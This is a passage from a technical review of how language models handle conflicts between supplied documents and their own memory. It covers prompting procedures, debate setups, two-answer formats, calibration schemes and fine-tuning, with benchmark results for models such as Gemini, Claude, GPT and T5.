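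Their test set, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions from three public collections, each paired with its original document and an altered version. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash altered the documents by swapping entities, shifting dates, introducing logical contradictions or adding distracting evidence. The researchers checked 200 of the altered documents by hand and found a valid conflict in 92%. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini-2.5-Flash itself answered correctly.

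| Prompt | Entity swap | Logical contradiction | Date shift | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question without document | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 62.0 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| Conflict-aware instruction | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Five steps | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

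The conflict-aware instruction is a short paragraph that tells the model to rely on the document where it agrees with well-established facts, to prefer the more reliable information where it doesn't, and to write no intermediate reasoning. This instruction alone improves on the standard prompt by 10.5 points, though part of that gain may arise because the standard prompt is handicapped by asking for an answer "based on the context". The five steps add another 4.6 points, for a total gain of 15.1. Almost all of the additional gain is on swapped entities and logical contradictions, where the model has to isolate a single false claim in the document. On shifted dates and distracting evidence, the differences between the three prompts are within the margin of error.

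Gemini answered only 43.7% of the entity-swap questions correctly from memory, but 88.0% when it used the five steps with a document altered to mislead it. So for at least 44% of these questions, it was wrong without the document and right with it, and it can't have used its closed-book answer to correct the document. Chen and colleagues suggest that many alterations changed one premise and left other evidence for the answer in place, and that their scoring may have credited some hedged answers. Much of the five steps' success may therefore come from helping the model notice inconsistencies within the document, which is useful but is a different skill from noticing that a coherent document contradicts its memory.

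A second test comes closer to that skill. Chen and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception for each question as the document. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly with the standard prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. The remaining 38.0% include hedges and refusals as well as cases where it accepted the misconception. The researchers didn't measure how many of these questions Gemini could answer without a document or report results for the conflict-aware instruction, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the steps.

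Removing the step that isolates the false premise lowered average accuracy on Epi-Scale from 78.1% to 65.1%, and removing the comparison step instead lowered it to 66.0%. Both figures are close to the accuracy of ordinary chain-of-thought and below that of the single conflict-aware instruction. On shifted dates and distracting evidence, the shortened procedures did worse than the standard prompt with no steps, averaging about 57% compared with 68.8%.

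The researchers also tested whether the extra writing alone explains the gain. Their sham prompt has five steps and a similar length, but it asks the model to restate the question, restate the document, list the names and key terms, identify the type of question, and answer "based on the context". Accuracy was 40.1%, far below even the standard prompt. Restating a false document may make the model more likely to accept it, or the model may have failed to put its answer in the required format, a possibility the researchers did not check. The result shows that not just any five steps improve accuracy. But the last step tells the model to rely on the document, so the sham prompt differs from the real procedure in which source it favours as well as in what the steps ask for.

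The gains were smaller on Anthropic's Claude models. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.2% for Haiku, from 76.0% to 80.6% for Sonnet and from 79.4% to 82.0% for Opus, while chain-of-thought prompting lowered it for all three. The Claude models had less to gain because the altered documents misled them less often from the start, possibly because another company's model had written those documents. Each figure comes from a single run, and the differences were not tested for significance. The Claude comparison also leaves out the conflict-aware instruction, which could account for the whole gain. The procedure takes about three times the computation and produces many more wrong answers when the document is correct.

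### Getting an independent answer from memory

In Context-Driven Decomposition, as in the four-step prompt of Wang and colleagues, the model states what it remembers while the document is already in the prompt. This creates a considerable risk that the document will change what the model reports remembering, because text can shift a model's judgement even when it is about something else. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models judged true and false statements about wind energy, with and without passages on other subjects in the prompt. The passages neither repeated the false statements nor offered evidence about them. All five models accepted more false statements when the passages were present, by about 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. Acceptance of false statements rose 14.22 points more than acceptance of true ones, so a general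 tendency to agree does not fully explain the effect. A document that asserts the false claim outright would presumably have more influence.

A model can also go wrong after it has written down the right facts. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which a model that handles both images and text first explained, correctly, that a heart attack is a circulation problem and a cardiac arrest is an electrical one. After reading a misleading list of answer options, it concluded that the two were equivalent because both involve inadequate blood flow.

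The simplest way to protect the memory answer is to ask for it in a separate request that contains only the question. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that gets a closed-book answer this way and a second answer from the retrieved documents, then uses a structured prompt to have a language model compare them. When the answers disagree, the system uses the one from the documents, which corrects outdated memory but also passes on false claims from the documents. A designer who wanted to flag contradictions could keep the comparison and drop that rule. The method needs a question, so if someone pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the system would first have to turn the report's claims into questions.

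### A debate with one uninformed side

*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a debate among three copies of the same model and withholds the passage from one of them. The defender sees the question and the passage and argues for the passage's answer. The critic sees only the question, argues for the closed-book answer, and claims that the passage is misleading. The judge reads the exchange over six rounds and rules on whether the passage is reasonable. The procedure uses the verdict the judge finally settles on.

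The system also estimates how confident the model is in its closed-book answer, from the probabilities it assigned to the words of that answer. Claude models don't reveal these probabilities, so for them the researchers sampled 16 more answers and counted how many matched the first. With a threshold of 0.90, the final answer follows this rule:

$$a_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{document}} & \text{if the passage is reasonable} \\ a_{\text{memory}} & \text{if it is unreasonable and confidence} \geq 0.90 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

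The threshold is meant to pick out facts the model knows. Across the five models tested, over 88% of the answers above the threshold were to questions the model answered correctly in at least 85% of 32 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the procedure on 600 questions from ClashEval, a dataset that pairs questions with passages. Half of the passages were accurate, and the rest had been altered to include errors of varying size. For example, if a village census was held in 2006, an altered passage might give the year as 1966 or, more blatantly, 2106. The table compares the procedure with a plain debate, in which three copies of the model all see the passage, discuss their answers for up to five rounds and vote if they still disagree. It shows the percentage of correct answers for accurate passages, for altered passages and overall.

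| Model | Plain debate: sound / altered / overall | Uninformed critic: sound / altered / overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.3 / 20.3 / 59.3 | 95.7 / 29.7 / 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 / 44.3 / 70.8 | 94.7 / 54.5 / 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 98.7 / 29.7 / 64.2 | 95.3 / 49.9 / 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.0 / 47.3 / 72.7 | 91.0 / 47.9 / 69.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7 / 22.3 / 60.5 | 95.0 / 28.4 / 61.7 |

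The uninformed critic helped Claude Haiku 3.5 most, raising its accuracy on altered passages by 20 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the five models in the plain debate, gained almost nothing on altered passages and lost 7 points on sound ones. Sonnet scored 70.9% overall with an ordinary prompt containing four examples and a direct question, slightly better than it did in the debate with the uninformed critic. Each half of the test has only 300 questions, and the overall differences for Sonnet and Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance.

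Zhou and colleagues also tested debates with different numbers of rounds in which the judge sees the passage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the right answer for 50.3% of the altered passages after one round and 24.7% after five. Accuracy fell most for the smallest errors, from 46.7% to 3.3%, and a human reader would also be likely to miss these. Over the same rounds, accuracy on correct passages rose from 61.7% to 99.3%. More discussion made the judge more likely to accept the document, whether it was right or wrong.

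Withholding the passage from the critic reduces this influence but doesn't eliminate it, because the critic reads the defender's arguments and may quote them. The critic's objections are also poor evidence of a conflict, since its role requires it to object even when the closed-book answer and the passage agree. The judge's verdict, or a comparison of the two initial answers, would be a more meaningful flag. Zhou and colleagues measured only answers, so it isn't yet known how well the verdict would work as a warning.

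### Answering first, then siding with memory

Knowledge-Anchor, one of the prompts that Lai and Huang tested in *FutureBench*, uses a single request to instruct the model to determine its own answer before reading the passage, and then check whether the passage supports it. If the passage contradicts the answer, the model should assume the passage is wrong and keep its answer. If it has no answer of its own, it should use the passage with care.

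The prompt did not help. On the 902 questions about the most recent events, o4-mini adopted the false answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the baseline prompt. The prompt with a warning about misleading passages lowered the rate to 75.2%. A third prompt contains no sequence of steps, only an instruction to weigh the passage against the model's own knowledge and prefer that knowledge if the passage seems wrong. It lowered the rate to 69.0%, but Lai and Huang did not test how it affects answers when the passage is true.

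These questions were a poor test of the idea behind Knowledge-Anchor. Without a passage, o4-mini could answer only 10.0% of questions about the full set of events after its training ended, so it seldom had an answer of its own to keep. The prompt also forbids any explanation, so the first answer never appears in the visible response. Lai and Huang did not run Knowledge-Anchor on the earlier events, where o4-mini knew most of the answers and the instruction could have made a real difference.

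Lai and Huang tested visible steps on 31 cases in which o4-mini had given the right answer without a passage and again under the baseline, but had switched to the false answer under Verify. One question asked when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The right answer was 14 October 2025, but the passage gave a date in 2028. The new prompt had the model state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still adopted the false answer in 27 of the 31 cases. Its responses neither mentioned its earlier answer nor flagged a conflict, and some of the longer ones argued for the false claim. Lai and Huang chose these cases because the model had already switched to the passage's answer once, so the rate can't be applied to typical questions. But the result is direct evidence that a model can have the right answer, be explicitly asked to state it, and give the document's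 answer instead.

The same benchmark includes questions about events after training, for which the models' memory is missing or out of date. With the baseline prompt, the six models answered between 71.6% and 86.9% of these questions correctly when given a true passage, and adopted the planted answer between 71.6% and 94.1% of the time when given a false one. They readily used documents about unfamiliar events but had little means of telling which were true.

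Asking the models for a check also made them more cautious with true passages. Under Verify, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on true passages about these events fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, and 290 of its correct answers became abstentions. Accuracy also fell for earlier events, which the models knew, with GPT-5.1 dropping from 92.3% to 62.5% on true passages. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly with both the true and the false passage under the baseline, but under Verify it abstained with the true passage and gave the planted answer with the false one.

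A rule that favours memory could do similar damage when the document is newer, but the effects were small for o4-mini on the 902 recent questions. With true passages, the prompt that warns of misleading passages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and Knowledge-Anchor raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.1. However, the model mostly didn't know about these events, so it rarely had an outdated answer that conflicted with the passage. A question such as who the reigning football world champions are would be a harder test of the rule, because a model trained before the 2026 final has a definite and outdated answer.

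### Identifying the kind of conflict

Whether the right response is to update an answer, reject a document or present both sides depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, therefore had models identify the type of conflict before answering. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, comes from Google and has 458 queries, with about nine web search results for each. Expert annotators sorted the queries into five categories:

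| Category | Queries | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A clear, direct answer |
| Complementary information | 115 | The partial answers combined, without framing them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the disagreement |
| Outdated information | 62 | The most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source |

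All of these conflicts lie between documents, so the results don't measure whether a model would notice a conflict with its own memory.

Cattan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response had the form expected for its category of conflict. The judge agreed with human ratings on 89% of a sample. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately between 59.4% and 68.3% of the time. Having the model classify the conflict in one request and answer in another raised the score by about 9 points on average. Having it do both in a single response raised the score by a reported average of 5.5 points, though the figures for the individual models average nearly 7. Supplying the correct category raised the score by 24 points. Most of the remaining room for improvement therefore depends on classifying the conflict correctly, which the best model did for only 65.3% of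 the queries.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, nearly all of the gain from the two-request method came from contested questions. Its score there rose from 36.2% to 73.3% because it now presented both sides instead of choosing one. When it had to consider what kind of conflict there might be, its score on queries without one dropped from 78.4% to 74.7% with the two-request method and to 71.0% with the single-response method. In a sample of its errors, Cattan and colleagues found that it often hedged on such queries, a mild form of false alarm.

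The categories would be useful for conflicts with memory, where it matters most whether the memory is outdated or the document is false. But the model often lacks the clues that helped here. The search results came with publication dates, where available, and several other pages to compare, while a pasted document may have neither.

### Conflicts noticed and then dropped

The more steps a task has, the more chances a model has to drop a conflict before its final answer. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Accurate but Not Humble*, using agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as web search. In one kind of task, an agent received a question with two contradictory passages. In the other, it carried out a long research task on which the underlying model had started with a confident but wrong answer. A separate model,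 GPT-5, checked the intermediate steps for signs that the agent had recognised a conflict, and checked whether the final response expressed any uncertainty.

Agents mentioned the competing answers most often in the first tenth of a run. Some of the most accurate agents recognised a conflict during the run but then gave a wrong final answer without a warning. The judgements are somewhat uncertain, since human annotators agreed with one another on only 76.0% of the intermediate steps, compared with 85.3% of the final responses. When the researchers added a system prompt instruction encouraging agents to be more open about uncertainty, the agents often admitted uncertainty more frequently in their final responses, but they also solved fewer tasks.

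## Giving one answer from memory and one from the document

A model that detects a conflict while working can still leave it out of its final response. One way to prevent this is to prompt the model for two labelled answers, one from the document and one from memory, instead of a verdict on the document. For the page about knuckle cracking, these would be "yes" and "no". The reader can then see the conflict without the model having to determine whether there is one.

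### Asking for both answers

Wang and colleagues gave models an altered passage and a question about the altered fact, and told them to answer "based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively". The document answer counted as correct if it matched the altered item, and the memory answer counted as correct if it matched the model's closed-book answer. The test therefore measures whether the model reports both sources faithfully, and an answer can count as correct without being true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

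| Prompt | GPT-3.5: memory / document / both | GPT-4: memory / document / both |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.0 / 35.0 / 3.1 | 20.6 / 62.8 / 5.7 |
| Few-shot | 37.2 / 76.5 / 28.5 | 63.8 / 92.3 / 60.4 |
| Self-ask | 61.1 / 73.5 / 46.4 | 68.4 / 88.0 / 61.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.5 / 78.2 / 47.3 | 69.1 / 87.7 / 62.5 |
| Generated knowledge | 64.3 / 81.4 / 55.1 | 72.3 / 86.5 / 65.6 |
| Separated sources | 65.8 / 81.5 / 56.9 | not tested |

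Given only the instruction, GPT-3.5 usually gave one answer instead of two, so it got both answers right in only 3.1% of cases. Much of GPT-4's difficulty seems to have been with the format, since two worked examples raised its score from 5.7% to 60.4%. With the examples, both models got the answer from memory wrong more often than the answer from the document.

The last row is a prompt that Wang and colleagues designed to keep the two sources separate. It uses words such as "solely" and "disregard", and it repeats the question between the two answers because models tended to lose track of information in long texts. In a sample response about the trade-balance passage, GPT-3.5 first gave "trade balance" as the passage's answer. It then wrote an instruction to disregard the passage, restated the question, and answered "Pareto efficiency".

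This prompt beat generated knowledge prompting by only 1.8 points. On this test, generated knowledge prompting starts by giving the model the question without the passage, so the passage can't influence what the model recalls. That may be why it did nearly as well without special wording, and why it had the highest score with GPT-4.

A comparison of four wordings also suggests that "solely" has a modest effect. With few-shot prompting, GPT-3.5 got both answers right 27.8% of the time under the original instruction. Telling it plainly to produce two responses, one from each source, raised this to 42.0% and accounted for most of the gain. Adding "solely" to both halves of the instruction raised it to 45.5%.

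Asking for two answers can bring out knowledge that a yes-or-no question misses. In the locating test on the trade-balance passage, GPT-3.5 never produced the term "Pareto efficiency" with chain-of-thought prompting, but it did when Wang and colleagues asked it for two answers. This is one example from an old model, and current models would probably score much higher on the whole test. But as Luo and colleagues point out, the test covers only answers that someone has asked for, and a user who doesn't suspect the document has no reason to ask.

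### Training a model to give both answers

A developer can train the model to give both answers every time, without being asked. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) did this in *DisentQA* with T5, a Google model whose largest version has 11 billion parameters. They built four kinds of training example from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each with a passage and a short answer. The four kinds are shown here for the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

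| Passage | Document answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine's seven neighbours | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random, about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The altered passages come from entity substitution, so they exist only for questions whose answer is a name, date or similar item. The training set has 30,653 of them and 85,540 examples of each of the other kinds. The empty and random passages teach the model to leave the document answer blank instead of filling it in from memory.

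In every example, the target for the memory answer is the dataset's answer, whether or not T5 could already produce it. A version of T5 trained to answer without a passage got only 27.7% of the test questions right. So for many training questions, the answer was not in T5's memory, and the training either taught the model a new fact or taught it to guess.

Aharoni and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of these examples. Some of the models give one answer and others give two. The table compares an ordinary one-answer model with the three two-answer models, and its figures are percentages of 1,365 test questions.

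| Training passages | Document answer right, original passage | Document answer right, altered passage | "Unanswerable" for a random passage | Two answers identical, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only (one answer) | 79.3 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Original and altered | 80.4 | 76.9 | – | 92.5 |
| Original, empty and random | 80.2 | 64.6 | 35.6 | 99.7 |
| All four | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 18.5 |

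The model learned to separate its memory from the document only when trained on the full mixture. When trained with altered passages but without unanswerable ones, it still gave the same answer twice for 92.5% of altered passages, even though every altered training example had two different answers. With the full mixture, the model also followed altered passages much more closely, though it scored about one point lower on original ones. A one-answer model trained on the same mixture did equally well on altered passages (85.0%), so that improvement came from the training examples, not from giving two answers.

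Given a passage saying that the philosopher John Locke had painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, the model correctly separated the two answers, giving "John Locke" from the document and "Michelangelo" from memory. It failed to separate them when a passage credited psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, and gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers.

### When the memory answer depends on the document

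In DisentQA, the model's answer from memory varied with the document that accompanied the question, though it should have stayed the same. The table shows how often the fully trained model's memory answer was right on the same test questions.

| Passage | Memory answer right (%) |
|---|---|
| Empty | 31.1 |
| Random | 30.2 |
| Altered | 44.7 |
| Original | 74.9 |

The increase with original passages occurred because the two answers were always identical in that part of the training, so the model was rewarded for copying the document answer into the memory slot. With altered passages, Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model used hints in the text. A passage about "Brazil" that lists Poland, Slovakia and Belarus as neighbours still describes Ukraine, and a model can work that out even if it could not recall the answer from the question alone.

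For a question about "the guy on Keeping Up with the Kardashians", the model's memory answer changed with the name in the passage. It was Scott Disick when the passage named Jonathan Cheban, and Kanye West when the researchers had changed that name to Jason Momoa. Both answers are defensible, but a stable memory answer would not depend on the passage.

This makes the label less reliable, which matters most when the two answers agree. For at least 44% of the questions, the model's memory answer was right with the original passage and wrong without it. The reader would see two sources agreeing when the document was the only one. A false document can produce the same effect, as in the Remak case, and the format then makes the error look better supported when it was meant to expose it.

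Much of what the model recalled came from fine-tuning. On questions whose answers never appeared in the training set, accuracy with an empty passage dropped from 31.1% to 7.4%. Aharoni and colleagues say the model strongly tended to repeat answers from fine-tuning. This weakens the label further, because the aim was to report what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues found that documents also influence the stated memory of GPT-5.2, which is newer and larger than T5. Later systems also give two answers but obtain the memory answer by prompting. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes one that writes one response from the model's knowledge and another from the retrieved text only, then uses a third prompt to compare them for differences in names, dates and values. Its output states whether the two conflict, while DisentQA leaves that judgment to the reader.

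### Who should decide

Wang and colleagues have the model give both answers without choosing between them, because they think the user should choose. They add that a model that reports both is harder to manipulate with a single planted document and better reflects the range of opinion on political questions.

In Cattan and colleagues' scheme, the right response depends on the kind of conflict, so the model would have more to do. A response that ignored a false source without mentioning it would meet their standard for misinformation but not Wang and colleagues' standard. This difference matters more when the source is a report that the user supplied and intends to use than when it is one wrong web page among nine.

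*Don't Pick a Winner* (October 2026) argues that the choice should depend on how reliable the documents are in a given setting, and that no rule fixed in advance can take this into account. The argument uses a simple score: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an answer found in a document is right. If a method ignores $\pi$, its average score is

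$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores on right and wrong documents. This is a straight line in $\pi$. Someone who knows $\pi$ can switch methods as it changes, and so do at least as well as every fixed method at every value. The proof assumes that settings differ only in how many documents are wrong, and not in the kind of errors they contain.

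The paper tests this on GRACE, a benchmark of questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with four versions of the retrieved facts: one correct, one missing a needed fact, one with that fact replaced by a false one, and one with both the true and the false fact. Since the question stays the same, any change in the answer is due to the document. The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

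| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Both | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the document | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent of several answers | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Memory first, then the document | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Memory only | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Proposed system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

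The first and third rows illustrate the argument. In a mixture of right and wrong documents, the single prompt scores higher under the formula only if more than about 65% of the documents are right. Below that, starting from memory scores higher.

A large disagreement between the sources doesn't show which one is right either. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. On wrong documents, this weight averaged 0.375 when Llama-3.1-8B's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it didn't help identify which source to trust. On questions that Llama could answer without a document, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 69.7% of the wrong documents, compared with 19.9% for the single prompt.

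The proposed system has the model write short notes from memory that confirm, contradict or add to the retrieved facts. It does this six times and counts how often each note recurs, on the assumption that a model's guesses vary more than the facts it has learned. A small classifier uses this count and other features to estimate whether the note is true, and the estimate determines whether the wording is "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then answers in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

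If the task requires a single answer, another classifier estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate is right. It learned from data in which $\pi_0 = 0.25$, meaning that one document in four was entirely sound. The user states the $\pi$ that applies in their own setting, and the system adjusts each candidate that comes from the document:

$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \log\frac{P}{1-P} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

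Suppose a document's answer has a probability of 0.40, and the user believes 75% of their documents are right. The adjustment multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to about 0.86. The system gives the most likely answer if its probability exceeds 0.5, and otherwise abstains.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. Most of the gain came from cases where the document was wrong. Writing notes seems to matter most. When the document was wrong but Qwen could answer the question unaided, it answered correctly 8.2% of the time with the single prompt and 67.0% with the notes. For Llama, the rate rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

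However, the model sees the retrieved facts while it writes the notes, so the notes are not a record of its memory alone. Between about 20% and 28% of the notes that could be checked were false, although only about 3% were both false and worded as "I am confident". The prompt for the two-part answer also describes the retrieved facts as "usually right", which is itself a fixed preference for them. The adjustment for $\pi$ affects only the single answer chosen afterwards.

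The comparison also favours the system because it is given the true share of right documents. Its competitors don't use this figure, and real users seldom know it. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain alterations, the system scored −29.1 with Llama and a stated $\pi$ of 0.25. It beat most alternatives, but a method that ignored the document scored −9.5. On the housing-law questions, where the models' memory was mostly wrong, it scored 2.0 with Qwen, against 11.4 for the single prompt. A user could estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of documents, but would have to repeat this for each new kind of source.

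### What a reader can do with two answers

Letting the user choose between the two answers helps only if the user has some basis for choosing. If the document is right in 90% of conflicts, a user who can't judge and picks at random will still be right at most half the time. That user would do better with a single answer from a system that takes the reliability of its documents into account.

Research on how people handle inconsistent answers is only indirect evidence here, because it doesn't test answers labelled as coming from memory and from a document. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an AI system called Theta. When Theta's explanation was inconsistent, their average confidence fell from 5.24 to 4.68, but their accuracy, which depended on whether Theta's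 answer was right, did not reliably change.

Agreement between the two answers can make people more confident. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 instances, but some became more confident. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. In another small study, described in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), a participant who saw ten responses to one prompt valued them as "a little bit more confirmation". If people treat repetition as confirmation, a memory answer copied from the document is worse than no second answer.

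Someone who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to choose between two answers with no other information. Besides the disputed sentence, the system could show a date for each answer, which would help when a fact is outdated. Wording that reflects the model's confidence, as in *Don't Pick a Winner*, could also help if that confidence is accurate for the kind of document at hand. The system can still recommend one answer as long as it also shows the other.

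### Measuring acknowledgement in longer answers

A test with two short answers is easy to score, but a report of several paragraphs is harder because it may mention a disagreement in one sentence and ignore it in the next. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether such responses made clear what came from the document and what came from the responding model, and whether the reader could verify the claim independently. Across the five models they tested, the origin of claims became less clear as the documents became more formal.

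Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a more mechanical measure for conflicts between documents. A language model splits a response into individual claims and compares each claim with each document, labelling it as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support, so a claim that acknowledges exceptions can be compatible with documents on both sides. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the two scores are

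$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{claims with both } D^+ \text{ and } D^- \text{ non-empty}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \text{average over claims of } \frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

CS-C is the fraction of claims that some documents support and others contradict. CS-R also reflects how many documents contradict those claims. Lower is better for both scores. In one example, documents disagreed about four of six claims, giving a CS-C of 0.67.

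The underlying detection works well. On 2,293 claims with accompanying documents, Gemini-3.5-Flash identified conflicts with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.901. Of 50 sampled errors, 28 were mistakes in the reference labels.

Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on 100 contested subjects. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with an instruction to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and 0.502 with detailed rules about attributing claims and noting disagreements. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the score from 0.539 to 0.558.

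Those small changes may partly reflect a flaw in the measure. If a report says that one source gives X and another gives Y, the splitting step can turn this into two claims, each contradicted by a document. A clear account of the disagreement would then score as badly as two unsupported assertions. The two-answer format has the same structure, so anyone using ConflictScore to evaluate it would need to keep each pair of answers together as one claim.

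ConflictScore could in principle cover conflicts with memory if the model's closed-book answer were included as another document. A response that followed either source would then contain a contested claim unless it described the disagreement. Liu and colleagues did not try this, but they did give models the conflicts detected between documents and have them answer again. On TruthfulQA questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right ones to wrong. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, which can mislead the model when it revises its answer. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because four retrieved pages contradicted it.

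## Training a model to detect contradictions

Prompts for GPT-3.5 had to counteract its tendency to answer "no conflict", whereas fine-tuning can change that tendency. A developer collects documents, labels each with the correct verdict, and adjusts the model's weights until it produces those verdicts.

### Building the training set

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, or have it write about a subject, with no document in the prompt. The reply stands for its memory.
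2. Collect or write documents on the same subject, some that agree with the reply and some that contradict it.
3. Label each document "conflict" or "no conflict" by comparing it with the reply.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the label when it sees only the document and the request for a verdict.

The closed-book reply helps to produce the label but stays out of the training prompt, so the model has to supply its own side of the comparison. Let $y_i$ be 1 if document $c_i$ conflicts with the reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid c_i)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers "yes". Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

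$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ y_i \log P_\theta(\text{yes} \mid c_i) + (1-y_i)\log P_\theta(\text{no} \mid c_i) \Big]$$

This formula has no term for the model's memory, so any feature of the document that predicts the label will lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to what the model remembers.

Wang and colleagues already had suitable data from their tests. The passage that GPT-3.5 wrote from memory gets the label "no", and the copy with a substituted or shuffled entity gets "yes".

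Labelling is harder with documents from elsewhere. The label should record whether the document contradicts the model's reply, regardless of which is true. The annotation guide in *ParamMute* (2025) also compares the reply with the correct answer. This is harmless when every document is correct, but a false document that repeats the model's mistake could be labelled a conflict even though the two agree. Most disagreements between human and model annotators fell in the guide's middle category, "somewhat conflict". Sun and colleagues describe the beliefs that pass their consistency filter as a conservative lower bound on what a model holds. Applying such a filter to training data would make the labels cleaner but discard usable examples.

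### Labels that belong to one model

A document can contradict one model's memory and agree with another's, so it may need different labels in the two models' training sets. Wang and colleagues note that their procedure has to elicit new passages for each model. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with a related method in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* and built a separate dataset for each of their five models.

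Labels also become outdated when a model's memory changes, which can happen through a developer's update or the fine-tuning itself. The DisentQA model, for example, began to repeat answers from its training set. Li and colleagues checked for one such change. Their training passages contained false answers, so they measured how often each model gave those answers from memory before and after training. The rate rose from 6.1% to 7.2% for one version of T5 and changed by less than a percentage point for the other four models. This suggests that training did little to add the false answers to the models' memory, but the check would not detect other changes.

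As a remedy, they propose having the model produce a new closed-book answer at each training step, so that the target always matches its current memory. They did not try this, and it would require running the model twice on each such example. The same idea could keep conflict labels up to date.

For some facts, whether a document should be labeled as contradicting a model's memory depends on how the question is worded, even if the model never changes. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive or head coach. They kept only the changes for which a model could produce the newer name. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model preferred the old name when the question didn't mention a date and the new name when it did. A document with the new name would contradict the first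 answer and agree with the second.

### What GPT-3.5 learned

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on passages about political science and tested it on passages about geology. Their collection has 455 subjects in political science and 460 in geology, each with an original and an altered passage.

On the noticing test, the fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.977, a recall of 0.930 and an F1 of 0.953. The best prompt, a four-step procedure, had an F1 of 0.802. On these figures, the fine-tuned model wrongly flags about 2% of unaltered passages, compared with about 9% for the four-step prompt and 0.1% for chain-of-thought. The comparison is a little uneven because the prompts' scores cover all 20 subjects, while the fine-tuned model's cover only geology. However, geology has a larger share of entity substitutions than the full collection (43% against 34%), and these are harder for models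 to detect than shuffled passages, so geology's mix of alterations is unlikely to have made the test easier.

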